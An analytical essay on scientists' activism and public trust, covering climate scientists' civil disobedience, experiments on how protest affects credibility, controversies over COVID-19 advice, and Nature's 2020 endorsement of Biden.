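In 2011 James Hansen, then director of a NASA climate institute, joined a protest outside the White House against Keystone XL, a planned oil pipeline from Canada. Police arrested him and about 140 others. Hansen has been arrested more than once. In *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate*, Perrin, Capstick and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier example, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was arrested for crossing a barricade at a protest against nuclear weapons tests.

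On 22 April 2017, hundreds of thousands of people joined the March for Science in Washington and other American cities. *Will the Big Turnout for the Science March Help or Hurt* (Masket, 2017) describes the march as a response to the Trump administration's hostility to the scientific community, including its restrictions on government research. The march was legal, but it started the custom of protesting in white lab coats to show who the scientists are, and later lawbreakers adopted it.

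Scientist Rebellion is an international network of researchers who use non-violent civil disobedience. In 2020 its founders spilled paint in a protest against the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The network became widely known in April 2022, when more than 1,000 scientists in 25 countries took part in its protests, according to New Internationalist. On 6 April the NASA climate scientist Peter Kalmus and three others blockaded a Los Angeles branch of JP Morgan Chase, a bank that invests heavily in fossil fuels. Daniel Grossman's *Nature* feature *Scientists under arrest* (2024) reports that police arrested Kalmus for trespassing and that his video of the protest drew about 700,000 page views. The same day, Rose Abramoff, a climate and soil scientist, chained herself to the White House fence. Scientific American's *Scientists Risk Arrest to Demand Climate Action* reports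 that police arrested her and six other demonstrators there and later released them.

That December Kalmus and Abramoff briefly held up a banner reading "Out of the lab & into the streets" at the annual conference of the American Geophysical Union, without permission. The union imposed sanctions on both, then reversed them after thousands of scientists wrote in support. Abramoff's employer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, dismissed her in January 2023 over the banner, not over her arrest. There is no sign that the public had asked for her dismissal.

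The protests and prosecutions have continued. Common Dreams' *Scientists take direct action against climate crisis* reports that organisers of a week of protests in May 2023 said police had arrested at least 19 scientists. According to Euronews' *From the lab to the streets*, in April 2025 the network listed dozens of scientists on trial, particularly in Germany. One of them, the physicist Leonardo Rebeschini, had spent seven days in custody. Another, a chemist and firefighter, explains in Scientist Rebellion's *Scientists on trial* that he is usually called to a fire when it is far too late to prevent it, and that he feels "the same calling from the climate crisis".

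### How many scientists protest

The best figures come from the survey by Fabian Dablander and colleagues, *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024), which had 9,220 respondents in 115 countries, from all fields and not just climate science. Perrin and colleagues set the numbers who had already acted beside the much larger numbers who said they were willing to:

| | Already engaged | Willing to engage |
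|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 29% | 58% |
| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

These percentages are probably too high for scientists as a whole. The researchers emailed more than 250,000 academics, and fewer than 4 percent replied. They acknowledge in *Scientists and climate change* (2024) that scientists already involved with climate change may have been more likely to answer. If none of the scientists who ignored the email had broken the law, the true share would be about 0.4 percent. It is also much easier to say yes to civil disobedience in a questionnaire than to take part in it.

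Dablander and colleagues think scientists face two sets of obstacles to protesting. The University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024) lists fear of losing credibility, doubts that protest works and not identifying with activists as reasons scientists may be unwilling. Those who are willing still need time, skills and a group to join. Fear of losing credibility is therefore only one of several reasons scientists stay away from protests, and it may not be the main one. In another survey of scientists, about 10 percent raised concerns that protesting might conflict with their role, for example by making them seem less objective.

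### The argument for civil disobedience

In *Actions speak louder than words*, Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024) make the fullest case for breaking the law. They belong to Scientist Rebellion or its British counterpart, Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, and they begin by saying that ordinary channels have failed. About 60 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions have occurred since the IPCC's first report in 1990. In their view, governments have the facts but listen to fossil fuel companies, which spend more than $120 million a year on lobbying American politicians. They argue that another report will not change that, but a mass movement might press governments hard enough to outweigh the lobbying.

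They also argue that scientists undermine their own warnings if they describe an emergency and then carry on as usual, because people may reasonably conclude that it isn't one. A scientist who risks a criminal record shows that she means what she says. Disruption also gets attention. In April 2022 scientists in London glued enlarged title pages of scientific papers to the ministry responsible for fossil fuels. Police arrested nine of them, and the protest made the front page of a national newspaper.

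The failure of ordinary methods is a reason to look for others, but it doesn't show that civil disobedience works. Wyatt and colleagues credit the protests that Hansen joined with stopping Keystone XL, but American presidents rejected, revived and finally cancelled the pipeline over the following ten years, so it is hard to say how much one wave of arrests contributed. They admit that activists have little evidence about which tactics work in which circumstances. Their historical examples are the suffragettes, Gandhi and the American civil rights movement, but those protesters mostly demanded rights for themselves or their own people, and they didn't depend on a reputation for impartial research.

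### The argument against

Opponents of civil disobedience start from the same five premises as opponents of advocacy, but P3, that taking a side removes the appearance of impartiality, seems more plausible for a scientist who is arrested at a protest than for one who writes to a newspaper. People tend to think of activists as militant, self-righteous and biased. A blockade also inconveniences bystanders, some of whom will object to the lawbreaking even if they agree with the cause.

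Scientists who protest in lab coats strengthen the complaint of colleagues who stay at home. They wear the coats because the public trusts scientists, so they are using a reputation that the whole profession built. If they expect trust in the profession to extend to them, they can hardly rule out that anger at them will extend to the profession (P4). Kalmus told E&E News that he was acting only on his own behalf and not representing his employer. It is fair to ask him to make that distinction, and Arthur Compton asked much the same of the atomic scientists in 1945, but it is in tension with a tactic that works only if people notice that the protester is a scientist.

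### Joining a protest compared with endorsing it

Two recent experiments appear to give opposite answers about credibility. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, ran theirs as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. In October 2024 they gave 2,856 Americans a short news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, based on real protests in New York. Some people read about a legal march and others about a blockade that ended in arrests. In each case the article did one of three things:

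- It mentioned only ordinary citizens.
- It added that an environmental scientist, Dr. Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest.
- It said that Fraser took part.

Readers said how much they trusted environmental scientists as a source of information about climate change, and those who had read about Fraser said how much they trusted him. The researchers reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one.

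The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 38 for environmental scientists in general, which is very strong evidence, but only 1.85 for Fraser, which is hardly evidence at all. If joining the protest changed his credibility, it appears to have raised it. Republicans did not react noticeably worse than Democrats to his involvement.

Fraser's involvement did not help the protesters either. Readers were no more opposed to offshore drilling when a scientist endorsed or joined the protest (a Bayes factor of 39 in favour of no effect). Readers also had a chance to win $100 and could pledge any part of it to an environmental group, but they did not pledge more when Fraser was involved. Many may barely have noticed him. When the researchers asked readers to summarise the article, only 29 percent of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining the protest. Every version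 also quoted what "scientists say" about limiting warming, so even the article about ordinary citizens drew on some scientific authority.

### An arrested scientist compared with a teacher

In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) compared activist scientists with non-activists. Every participant in their two experiments read profiles of an activist and a non-activist environmental scientist and rated both scientists.

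In the first experiment, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave talks and interviews. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a small effect (*d* = 0.15). They also rated the activist as slightly more hypocritical (*d* = 0.10), but no less moral or friendly, and agreed about equally with both messages.

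The rallies may not have caused even this small loss. The activist also described their research as "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics", while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Readers who rated the activist lower might have been reacting to the admission that research and politics were linked, which many scientists who march would never make.

The second experiment, with 636 Americans in September 2025, used a stronger contrast. One scientist organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block a goods train. The other taught, organised a lecture series and answered students' questions. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. The arrested scientist did worse on every measure:

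| Measure (scale) | Arrested | Teacher | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.07 | 6.07 | 0.67 |
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.98 | 0.47 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Reader's intention to act (0–10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

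In their abstract, Thürmer and colleagues call these negative effects "small but reliable", but four of the seven are larger than 0.5, which is conventionally a medium effect. In their closing paragraph, they more accurately describe the effects on perceived competence and hypocrisy as "moderate". They are right, though, that readers still thought fairly well of the arrested scientist, whose findings scored well above the midpoint of the scale.

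The drop in perceived benevolence is the most surprising result, because scientists who merely recommended a policy often kept or improved their reputation for meaning well. The wording of the questions may partly explain it. The benevolence scale included "responsible" and "considerate", and the expertise scale included "professional". Someone who blocks a train is arguably none of these, however good his research is. But readers also had less confidence in the arrested scientist's findings, which is harder to explain as disapproval of blocking trains.

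The ratings also count against the idea that breaking the law shows sincerity. Perrin and colleagues argue that a scientist's message is believable when the scientist's actions match it. Yet readers thought the arrested scientist was more of a hypocrite than the teacher, and rated the arrested scientist's concern for the environment slightly lower (*d* = 0.19).

### Why the two experiments disagree

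The studies hardly conflict on the credibility of the individual scientist. Dablander and colleagues compared an article in which a scientist, Fraser, joined a protest with one in which he endorsed it. He took the protesters' side in both. A third article didn't mention him, so they could not ask its readers about him. If taking a side cost him credibility, he would have lost it in both versions, and the experiment would have shown no difference. Perrin and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that protest does not seem to damage public trust in scientists. For the protester's own reputation, it shows only that the data contain little sign of an extra loss from taking part, beyond any loss from taking a side.

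Thürmer and colleagues made the missing comparison, but their method may have enlarged the gap. People who read about a patient teacher and an arrested scientist, one after the other, can easily guess what the study is about. The contrast with the teacher also makes the protester look worse than he would alone, and newspapers seldom print the two side by side. Since the order was random, comparing only the first profile each person read would largely remove this problem. The loss for an arrested scientist is probably real but smaller than the table shows.

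The disagreement about trust in the field is better explained by the groups the two teams asked about than by the missing comparison. On that question, Dablander and colleagues did have readers who had seen no scientist, and those readers trusted environmental scientists about as much as the others did. Thürmer and colleagues asked about scientists who study exactly what the arrested scientist studied, such as the effect of energy use on emissions, just after readers had rated that scientist in detail. Dablander and colleagues asked about environmental scientists in general, after an article in which many readers had overlooked Fraser. P4 may therefore be true of an arrested scientist's closest colleagues and barely noticeable beyond them. Even for those colleagues, the effect was less than half as large as the effect on the scientist's own expertise rating.

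An earlier experiment by Ronald Friedman, a psychologist at the University at Albany, complicates this account. Students read a mock newspaper article about a scientist's research on "wind stilling", a fall in average wind speeds caused by climate change. Those who read that the scientist had been arrested at a protest worried more about climate change, with effect sizes of around 0.35. *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that the scientist's credibility did not suffer.

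Thürmer and colleagues also attribute Friedman's finding of no credibility loss to the lack of a non-activist scientist for comparison. But earlier in their article they say that he compared activists with a scientist who was "just teaching", and Dablander and colleagues also mention a teaching version. If so, the design cannot explain his result, and the audience probably does. His students leaned left and strongly supported environmental action. In the experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, an arrest lowered the credibility of a scientist's findings by 1.8 points among people who did not call themselves activists, but by only 0.8 points among those who did. Friedman's result is still the best experimental support for the claim that an arrest signals urgency, but it comes from people who were already sympathetic.

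### The March for Science

Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same Americans three days before the march and two days after it. Liberals' attitudes toward scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative, but attitudes toward scientific research hardly changed.

The march shifted people's opinions of scientists in general, in both directions, even though most scientists did not march. Pew Research Center's *Americans Divided on Whether Recent Science Protests Will Benefit Scientists’ Causes* (2017) found that Democrats and younger adults were more likely to expect the march to build public support for science, while Republicans and older adults tended to doubt it.

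The two surveys were only five days apart, so few other events could have caused the change, though other political news might have contributed. Two days is also too soon to tell whether the change lasted. The march was partly a protest against a Republican president, so conservatives may have objected to its target more than to scientists marching. That would explain why Dablander and colleagues, whose article was about oil drilling, found no such split between the parties.

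All these results come from the United States, where climate change divides the parties unusually sharply. Dablander and colleagues cite a multi-country study in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some countries and lowered it in none.

### Is it worth the cost?

None of the experiments measured whether the protester seemed impartial, so they test P3 only indirectly. Arrested scientists did lose credibility, but more of the loss came from seeming inconsiderate or unprofessional than P3 implies. Marching or writing to politicians reduced credibility very little. The damage that critics of advocacy fear therefore seems more likely to follow an arrest than a speech, at least in America.

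Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on what the protest is for. Getting arrested seems a poor way to persuade undecided Americans. Readers became no more opposed to drilling, and they were less inclined to act on an arrested scientist's research than on a teacher's. Trust fell most among people who already had little trust in science and did little for the environment, and those are the people a persuader most needs to reach.

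But protesters may not be trying to win approval. Thürmer and colleagues point out that a disruptive protest can get an issue into the news, bring in new members or pressure officials even while it annoys much of the public. An experiment with a single article cannot measure any of these effects. Dablander and colleagues suggest surveying the same people before and after real protests that scientists join, which would at least show whether opinion changed.

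The risks and benefits of protesting also differ from one scientist to another. Someone who advises a government or explains floods on the evening news could lose a good deal of trust, and people might miss out on the advice. A soil scientist little known outside her field has much less public credibility to lose, and may gain her first large audience by chaining herself to a fence. Abramoff's case suggests that the greater risk for such a scientist is how her employer will react.

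## Scientists as advocates during the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and shops largely on the advice of epidemiologists, who had far more influence over daily life than any climate protester has had. Trust in scientists rose, which suggests that recommending policies does not destroy trust by itself. *An anchor in troubled times*, an analysis of German surveys, reports a "huge increase" in trust in science as the pandemic began, then a smaller decrease between April and November, and cites similar rises in several other countries. Perhaps frightened people turned to whoever seemed able to help. A larger decline came later in the United States, where the share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, according to Pew Research Center polls.

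Critics blame this decline on episodes in which scientists mixed advice with advocacy or hid conflicts of interest. Complaints about hidden conflicts of interest predate COVID-19.

### Swine flu and the WHO's advisers

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a swine flu pandemic on 11 June 2009, and governments bought large amounts of vaccine. Most infections were mild, and some European politicians accused drug companies of influencing the declaration. In June 2010 the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic flu drugs had taken money from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drugs. The WHO had not published these interests with the guidance. It also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, saying this protected them from pressure.

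Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. The alarm had some basis, since laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths and a 2012 study estimated the true number at roughly 284,000. The experts' advice may have been sound too, but governments spending millions on the drugs had good reason to want to know who had paid the experts.

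### The Lancet statement on the virus's origin

On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists in support of their colleagues in China. The signatories condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and declared no competing interests. One of them, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. Later that year, a campaign group obtained emails showing that Daszak had drafted the statement and wanted it to "not be identifiable as coming from any one organization or person". *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in June 2021.

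The scientists had some evidence. Several teams had studied the virus's genome and found that it resembled coronaviruses from wild animals. But a laboratory that collects natural viruses can also leak one, so this evidence did not rule out an accident. Read literally, the statement condemned only claims that people had made the virus, but many readers thought it also condemned claims of a laboratory accident.

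The signatories presented themselves as what Pielke calls science arbiters. Daszak hid a stake in the question, since an accident in Wuhan would have threatened his organisation's work. This differs from Pielke's stealth advocate, who hides a policy preference. Daszak's spokesman later said that Chinese scientists were receiving death threats and that the statement was meant to support them. Supporting them was a good reason to write the statement, but it did not justify leaving out the funding.

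The origin of the virus remains disputed. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. That June a WHO expert group thought the available evidence favoured an animal source, but said it could not exclude a laboratory leak without data that China had not supplied. The signatories may turn out to be right, but in February 2020 they were more certain than anyone could reasonably be. Any estimate of how much trust virologists lost over the affair is a guess, though the experiment by Barnes and colleagues on conflicts of interest suggests that the loss could be large among people who heard about the affair.

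### The advice against masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public but that health workers needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings for everyone, and the WHO began recommending them in June.

The early advice had some basis. Trials of masks against flu had mostly failed to show a clear benefit to the public, and health workers were short of masks. But the trials had not proved that masks didn't help, and listeners wondered why masks that protected nurses would not protect bus passengers. That June, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said worry about shortages had influenced the advice. To that extent, the officials acted as stealth issue advocates. They answered a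 factual question in a way that served a rationing policy, when they could have said that masks might help a little and asked people to leave them for nurses.

Defenders of the officials correctly point out that scientists learned in February and March 2020 that people without symptoms could spread the virus. This justified new advice, but not much more confidence about how well cloth masks worked. A Danish trial published that November was inconclusive. A large trial in Bangladesh the next year found that promoting surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 11 percent, but found no clear effect for cloth masks.

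*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* analysed comments on the CDC's Facebook page and classed 74 of them, or 7 percent, as furious that the agency had contradicted itself. Some of these came from people who had wanted to wear masks from the start. People who comment on an agency's page are hardly typical of the public, so the figure does not show how widespread the anger was.

### Imperial College's Report 9

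Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published their ninth report on the virus on 16 March 2020. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9 percent of those infected would die. If nobody did anything, about four fifths of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Isolating the sick and shielding the old would halve the deaths but still overwhelm hospitals. They therefore concluded that suppression, meaning much stricter measures until a vaccine arrived, was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Britain went into lockdown a week later.

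Ferguson advised the government as a science arbiter, but that sentence is issue advocacy. The report said that it did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, and nobody can judge which strategy is viable without considering them. The advocacy was open, though, because readers could see both the recommendation and what it left out.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths, which critics often cite as a failed prediction, assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, but almost everybody did. The report was right about the scale of the danger, since more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom eventually died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, despite lockdowns and vaccines. A better criticism is that the assumption was never likely to hold, because people would have stayed at home without an order once hospitals began to fill. The report itself called the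 absence of any spontaneous change unlikely. Like the most extreme climate scenario, its worst case was a legitimate calculation that gave a misleading picture of what would happen without a particular policy.

### The letter supporting the protests

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, crowds protested across the United States. Nearly 1,300 health workers and others signed an open letter that declined to condemn the protests as risky for spreading the virus and supported them as "vital to the national public health". The letter called white supremacy a lethal public health problem and advised protesters to wear masks and keep their distance. It added that this support did not extend to all gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders.

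The signatories were open about being issue advocates, as Pielke asks. They had evidence that racism harms health, including the higher death rate from COVID-19 among Black Americans, but they lacked evidence that these protests would reduce that harm by more than the harm from infections they might cause. A later study of hundreds of cities by the economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues found no overall rise in cases after the protests, partly because other residents stayed at home more. The protests therefore seem to have done less damage than many feared, but the signatories could not have known that in advance.

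Critics saw a double standard, since many of the same experts had told people not to hold funerals. Defenders answered that the protests were outdoors and that many protesters wore masks. These are good reasons to permit a protest, but they apply equally to an outdoor funeral or a masked rally against lockdown. The letter distinguished between gatherings by their causes. Anyone who valued those causes differently could reasonably conclude that the earlier advice had also contained a value judgement, which the experts had not mentioned.

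### The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

In October 2020 three professors from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford proposed ending most restrictions. In the *Great Barrington Declaration*, Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya (2020) argued that lockdowns were reducing childhood vaccinations and cancer screening, and that the working class and the young were suffering most. Under their proposal, which they called "Focused Protection", people at low risk would live normally and become immune through infection, while society protected the old and the ill, for example by testing nursing-home staff and delivering groceries to retired people.

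The Great Barrington Declaration was right about its main fact, that the risk of death was more than a thousand times higher in the old and infirm than in the young. But the success of its plan depended on how many vulnerable people would catch the virus anyway, which the declaration did not estimate.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 15 million of Britain's 67 million people are vulnerable and 4 percent of them die if infected, compared with 0.05 percent of everyone else. Together these rates give about the 0.9 percent in the Imperial report. With each person infecting 2.4 others, the simplest formula for herd immunity, the point at which new infections stop growing, is:

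share immune = 1 − 1/2.4 = 58 percent

That is about 39 million people. If all of them came from the low-risk group, 19,500 would die. But each 10 percent of the vulnerable group that caught the virus would add 60,000 deaths. The Stanford epidemiologist Yvonne Maldonado said that 40 percent of Americans were at elevated risk, which would make shielding them much harder.

Ten days after the declaration, *The Lancet* published the opposing *John Snow Memorandum*, which called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Its signatories thought shielding was impractical, doubted that immunity would last, and wanted restrictions until vaccines arrived. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (2020) reported that thousands of doctors and scientists had denounced the declaration's plan as dangerous and nearly impossible to carry out.

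Both groups were open issue advocates, but both claimed more authority than the evidence gave them. The Great Barrington Declaration opens with the words "As infectious disease epidemiologists", although closing schools also raises questions about education and fairness. The John Snow Memorandum put "scientific consensus" in its title even though thousands of scientists disagreed with it. The declaration came out of a meeting hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, which described the meeting as a response to "the unprecedented use of state compulsion".

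Nobody of comparable prominence acted as an honest broker by setting out the harms of each plan and who would bear them. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), could have commissioned such an analysis. Instead he emailed Fauci asking for "a quick and devastating published take down" of what he called three fringe epidemiologists. His defenders point out that he thought their plan would kill people and that he said much the same in public.

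Events have favoured each side on different points. Later American studies found larger learning losses where schools stayed remote for longer, which supports the declaration's concern about children. But Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who signed the declaration, expected in his defence of it, *COVID-19*, that any vaccine would arrive too late to prevent enormous harm to society. Britain gave its first vaccination outside a trial on 8 December 2020, nine weeks after the declaration was signed. Under the declaration's plan, many people would have caught the virus shortly before they could have had a vaccine.

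### What experiments found about reversals and uncertainty

None of these episodes was an experiment, and people who disliked lockdowns had other reasons to distrust the experts who recommended them. Researchers have tested several of the suspected causes separately.

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, studied reversals in official advice about COVID-19. In October 2020 they gave 300 Canadians and Americans four short passages about the virus. Some people read that officials had advised against masks "months ago" but now recommended them, while others read that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did. Both versions were true because the advice had changed during the spring. The other three passages, on distancing, children and spread by people without symptoms, stressed either change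 or consistency in the same way.

On seven-point scales, people reminded of changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness. They rated health authorities 0.47 points lower for expertise and 0.31 lower for trustworthiness, though the latter difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminders did not detectably change willingness to be vaccinated, but they made Canadians, though not Americans, less willing to download a contact-tracing app.

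In a second study of 1,399 Americans, some participants first read a short explanation of why advice changes as knowledge improves. Reminders that advice had changed lowered ratings of health authorities only among people who had not read the explanation. Officials could easily give such an explanation in advance, but it would be only partly honest about masks, because the early advice also reflected a shortage.

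Admitting uncertainty in advance seems to help for the same reason. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns asked 2,165 British residents in December 2020 about a hypothetical vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its safety or effectiveness, and others also saw a range. Everyone then learned that the real figure was at the bad end of that range. Seeing the range did not initially reduce willingness to be vaccinated. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were more willing than those who had seen only the single estimate. The result for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. The participants were unusually keen on vaccines, and the study measured belief in the figures rather than trust in whoever supplied them.

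Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) measured trust in experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks reduced willingness to take it but increased trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

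*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports a British trial from April 2021 that compared a message designed to persuade people to have the vaccine with a balanced one. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people trusted the balanced message no less overall, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted it slightly more. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They expected uncertainty to reduce trust most when the evidence supports what someone already believes, so a caveat may disappoint supporters but reassure sceptics.

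Disagreement among experts is harder to present well. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite reviews which found that people react worst to uncertainty when experts contradict each other, as happened in the dispute over the declaration, and much less badly when the data are limited. Silencing one side would hide the disagreement only until the emails became public.

Researchers have also tested the effects of politicians' involvement. In April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey reminded some of 1,900 Americans that President Trump had earlier played down the virus. They trusted the government less and were less likely to revise their expectations after seeing the CDC's projection of deaths. Gretton and colleagues point out that they may have been reacting to the earlier complacency rather than to the government's inconsistency. *Dangerous liaisons* (Farjam, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) found that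 1,131 residents of Lombardy were more sensitive to pro-social considerations when scientific experts recommended the pandemic measures.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. Criticism of the science did more damage when it came from Democrats, whom people expect to defend scientists. These studies are the closest experimental evidence on the June 2020 letter, but none tested scientists who seemed to relax their advice for a cause they supported.

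### Advocacy, error or false certainty

Advocacy has the weakest experimental support of the three. Scientists recommended drastic policies in the spring of 2020 while trust was rising, and in earlier vignette experiments only a few recommendations, such as compulsory flu shots, reduced a scientist's credibility. Error has more support, since reminders of changed advice lowered ratings by up to half a point. But an explanation given beforehand removed much of the harm, which suggests that people can forgive a change they have reason to expect.

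False certainty is the best-supported explanation for the loss of credibility, because vague reassurance reduced trust directly and a single confident number made later bad news more damaging. It also fits most of the episodes, since the officials who dismissed masks, the signatories in *The Lancet* and both sides in October 2020 all sounded surer than their evidence allowed. The June letter fits less well because critics objected mainly to inconsistent values.

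Scientists overstate their certainty partly because doing so can win support at first. Kreps and Kriner found that playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or even reduce trust. *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), Cornell University's account of their work, reports that alarming stories raised support for using models to guide policy by 21 percent, mostly among people with less scientific knowledge. An official who needs people to stay at home this week may think the immediate support is worth a possible loss of support or trust later.

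These experiments recorded reactions over minutes, but the real decline took years. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine. Almost 35 percent said that communication from scientists and politicians about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91 percent blamed incomprehensible communication and 61 percent said key information was missing. As with the Climategate surveys, though, someone who already disliked vaccines could easily give these answers.

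### Verdicts from 2025 and 2026

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that experts and officials ignored their own earlier plans, which had warned that the evidence for many restrictions was weak and the costs high. It also argues that experts treated dissenters as immoral instead of answering them, and that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived. The point about dissent is persuasive, but the comparison of states is less so because badly hit states had more reason to impose strict rules, and people in states with loose rules often stayed at home anyway.

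Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, argued in the *New York Times* in March 2025 that scientists had badly misled the public about a possible laboratory leak, because some who dismissed it in public had taken it seriously in private. Those scientists say they changed their minds within weeks as they studied the evidence. That may well be true, but they could have told the public how recently they had been unsure.

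Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry made nearly the opposite criticism of lockdown in November 2025, concluding that the government had acted too late. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. It also said that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary. The estimate of 23,000 deaths will not convince sceptics of Report 9, because it depends on the kind of model they distrust.

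In *Political polarization of trust in science*, Hyde (2026) disputes that there was a general collapse in trust, arguing that trust and distrust both increased during the pandemic as part of a longer political polarisation. Hyde sees misunderstanding of how science works as the underlying cause. But misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the distrust, because someone who understood science perfectly could still object to Daszak's missing disclosure.

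### The dissenters in office

Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, became director of the NIH in April 2025 and was also acting director of the CDC from February to August 2026. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He appointed Martin Kulldorff, another co-author of the declaration, as one of the replacements and later made him chair. That September the committee stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccination for everyone and left it to individual decisions. The American Academy of Pediatrics had already issued its own, broader recommendations, so parents now had conflicting advice from two groups of experts.

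Bhattacharya had complained that health officials suppressed dissent. In June 2025 hundreds of NIH employees challenged him with the *Bethesda Declaration*, which they modelled on his *Great Barrington Declaration*. It accused the agency's leaders of cancelling research for political reasons. He replied that it contained "fundamental misconceptions" but that respectful dissent was productive.

He also used lost trust as an argument for policy. When the government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines in August 2025, he wrote that the technology had failed to earn the public's trust. A vaccine does protect fewer people when many refuse it. But if distrust alone is enough to end research, people can end research by spreading distrust, as the tobacco companies hoped to do by manufacturing doubt.

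The change of leadership has not restored confidence in the CDC. In polls by KFF, a health policy research group, the share of Americans who trusted the agency for reliable vaccine information fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 57 percent in July 2025 and 50 percent in September 2025. In August 2025, the White House had dismissed the CDC's director, who had been in the job for less than a month. She said Kennedy had pressed her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance.

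## Political endorsements and the partisan divide in trust

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the American presidential election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. Its editorial, quoted by UnHerd (2023), called him "the nation's best hope" for repairing the damage of Donald Trump's presidency. *Scientific American* had already endorsed Biden, its first endorsement in 175 years, and 81 American Nobel laureates had also backed him. The *New England Journal of Medicine* called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" but, as *Scientific American* reported, did not endorse anyone.

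In Pielke's terms, the *Nature* editors were open issue advocates. But a voter who takes their advice has to accept a candidate's whole programme, most of which has little to do with science.

### Zhang's experiment

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang, a researcher at Stanford University's business school, tested how the endorsement affected trust. He ran an online experiment with 4,260 Americans between 28 July and 10 August 2021, having registered his plan beforehand. Half the participants read a summary of the endorsement, which said that Trump's pandemic response had been "disastrous" and that Biden would listen to science. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both messages described *Nature* as one of the world's most prestigious journals.

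Zhang analysed the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump. The table shows how reading about the endorsement changed their ratings, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Rating | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13* | +0.05 |
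| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16* | +0.02 |

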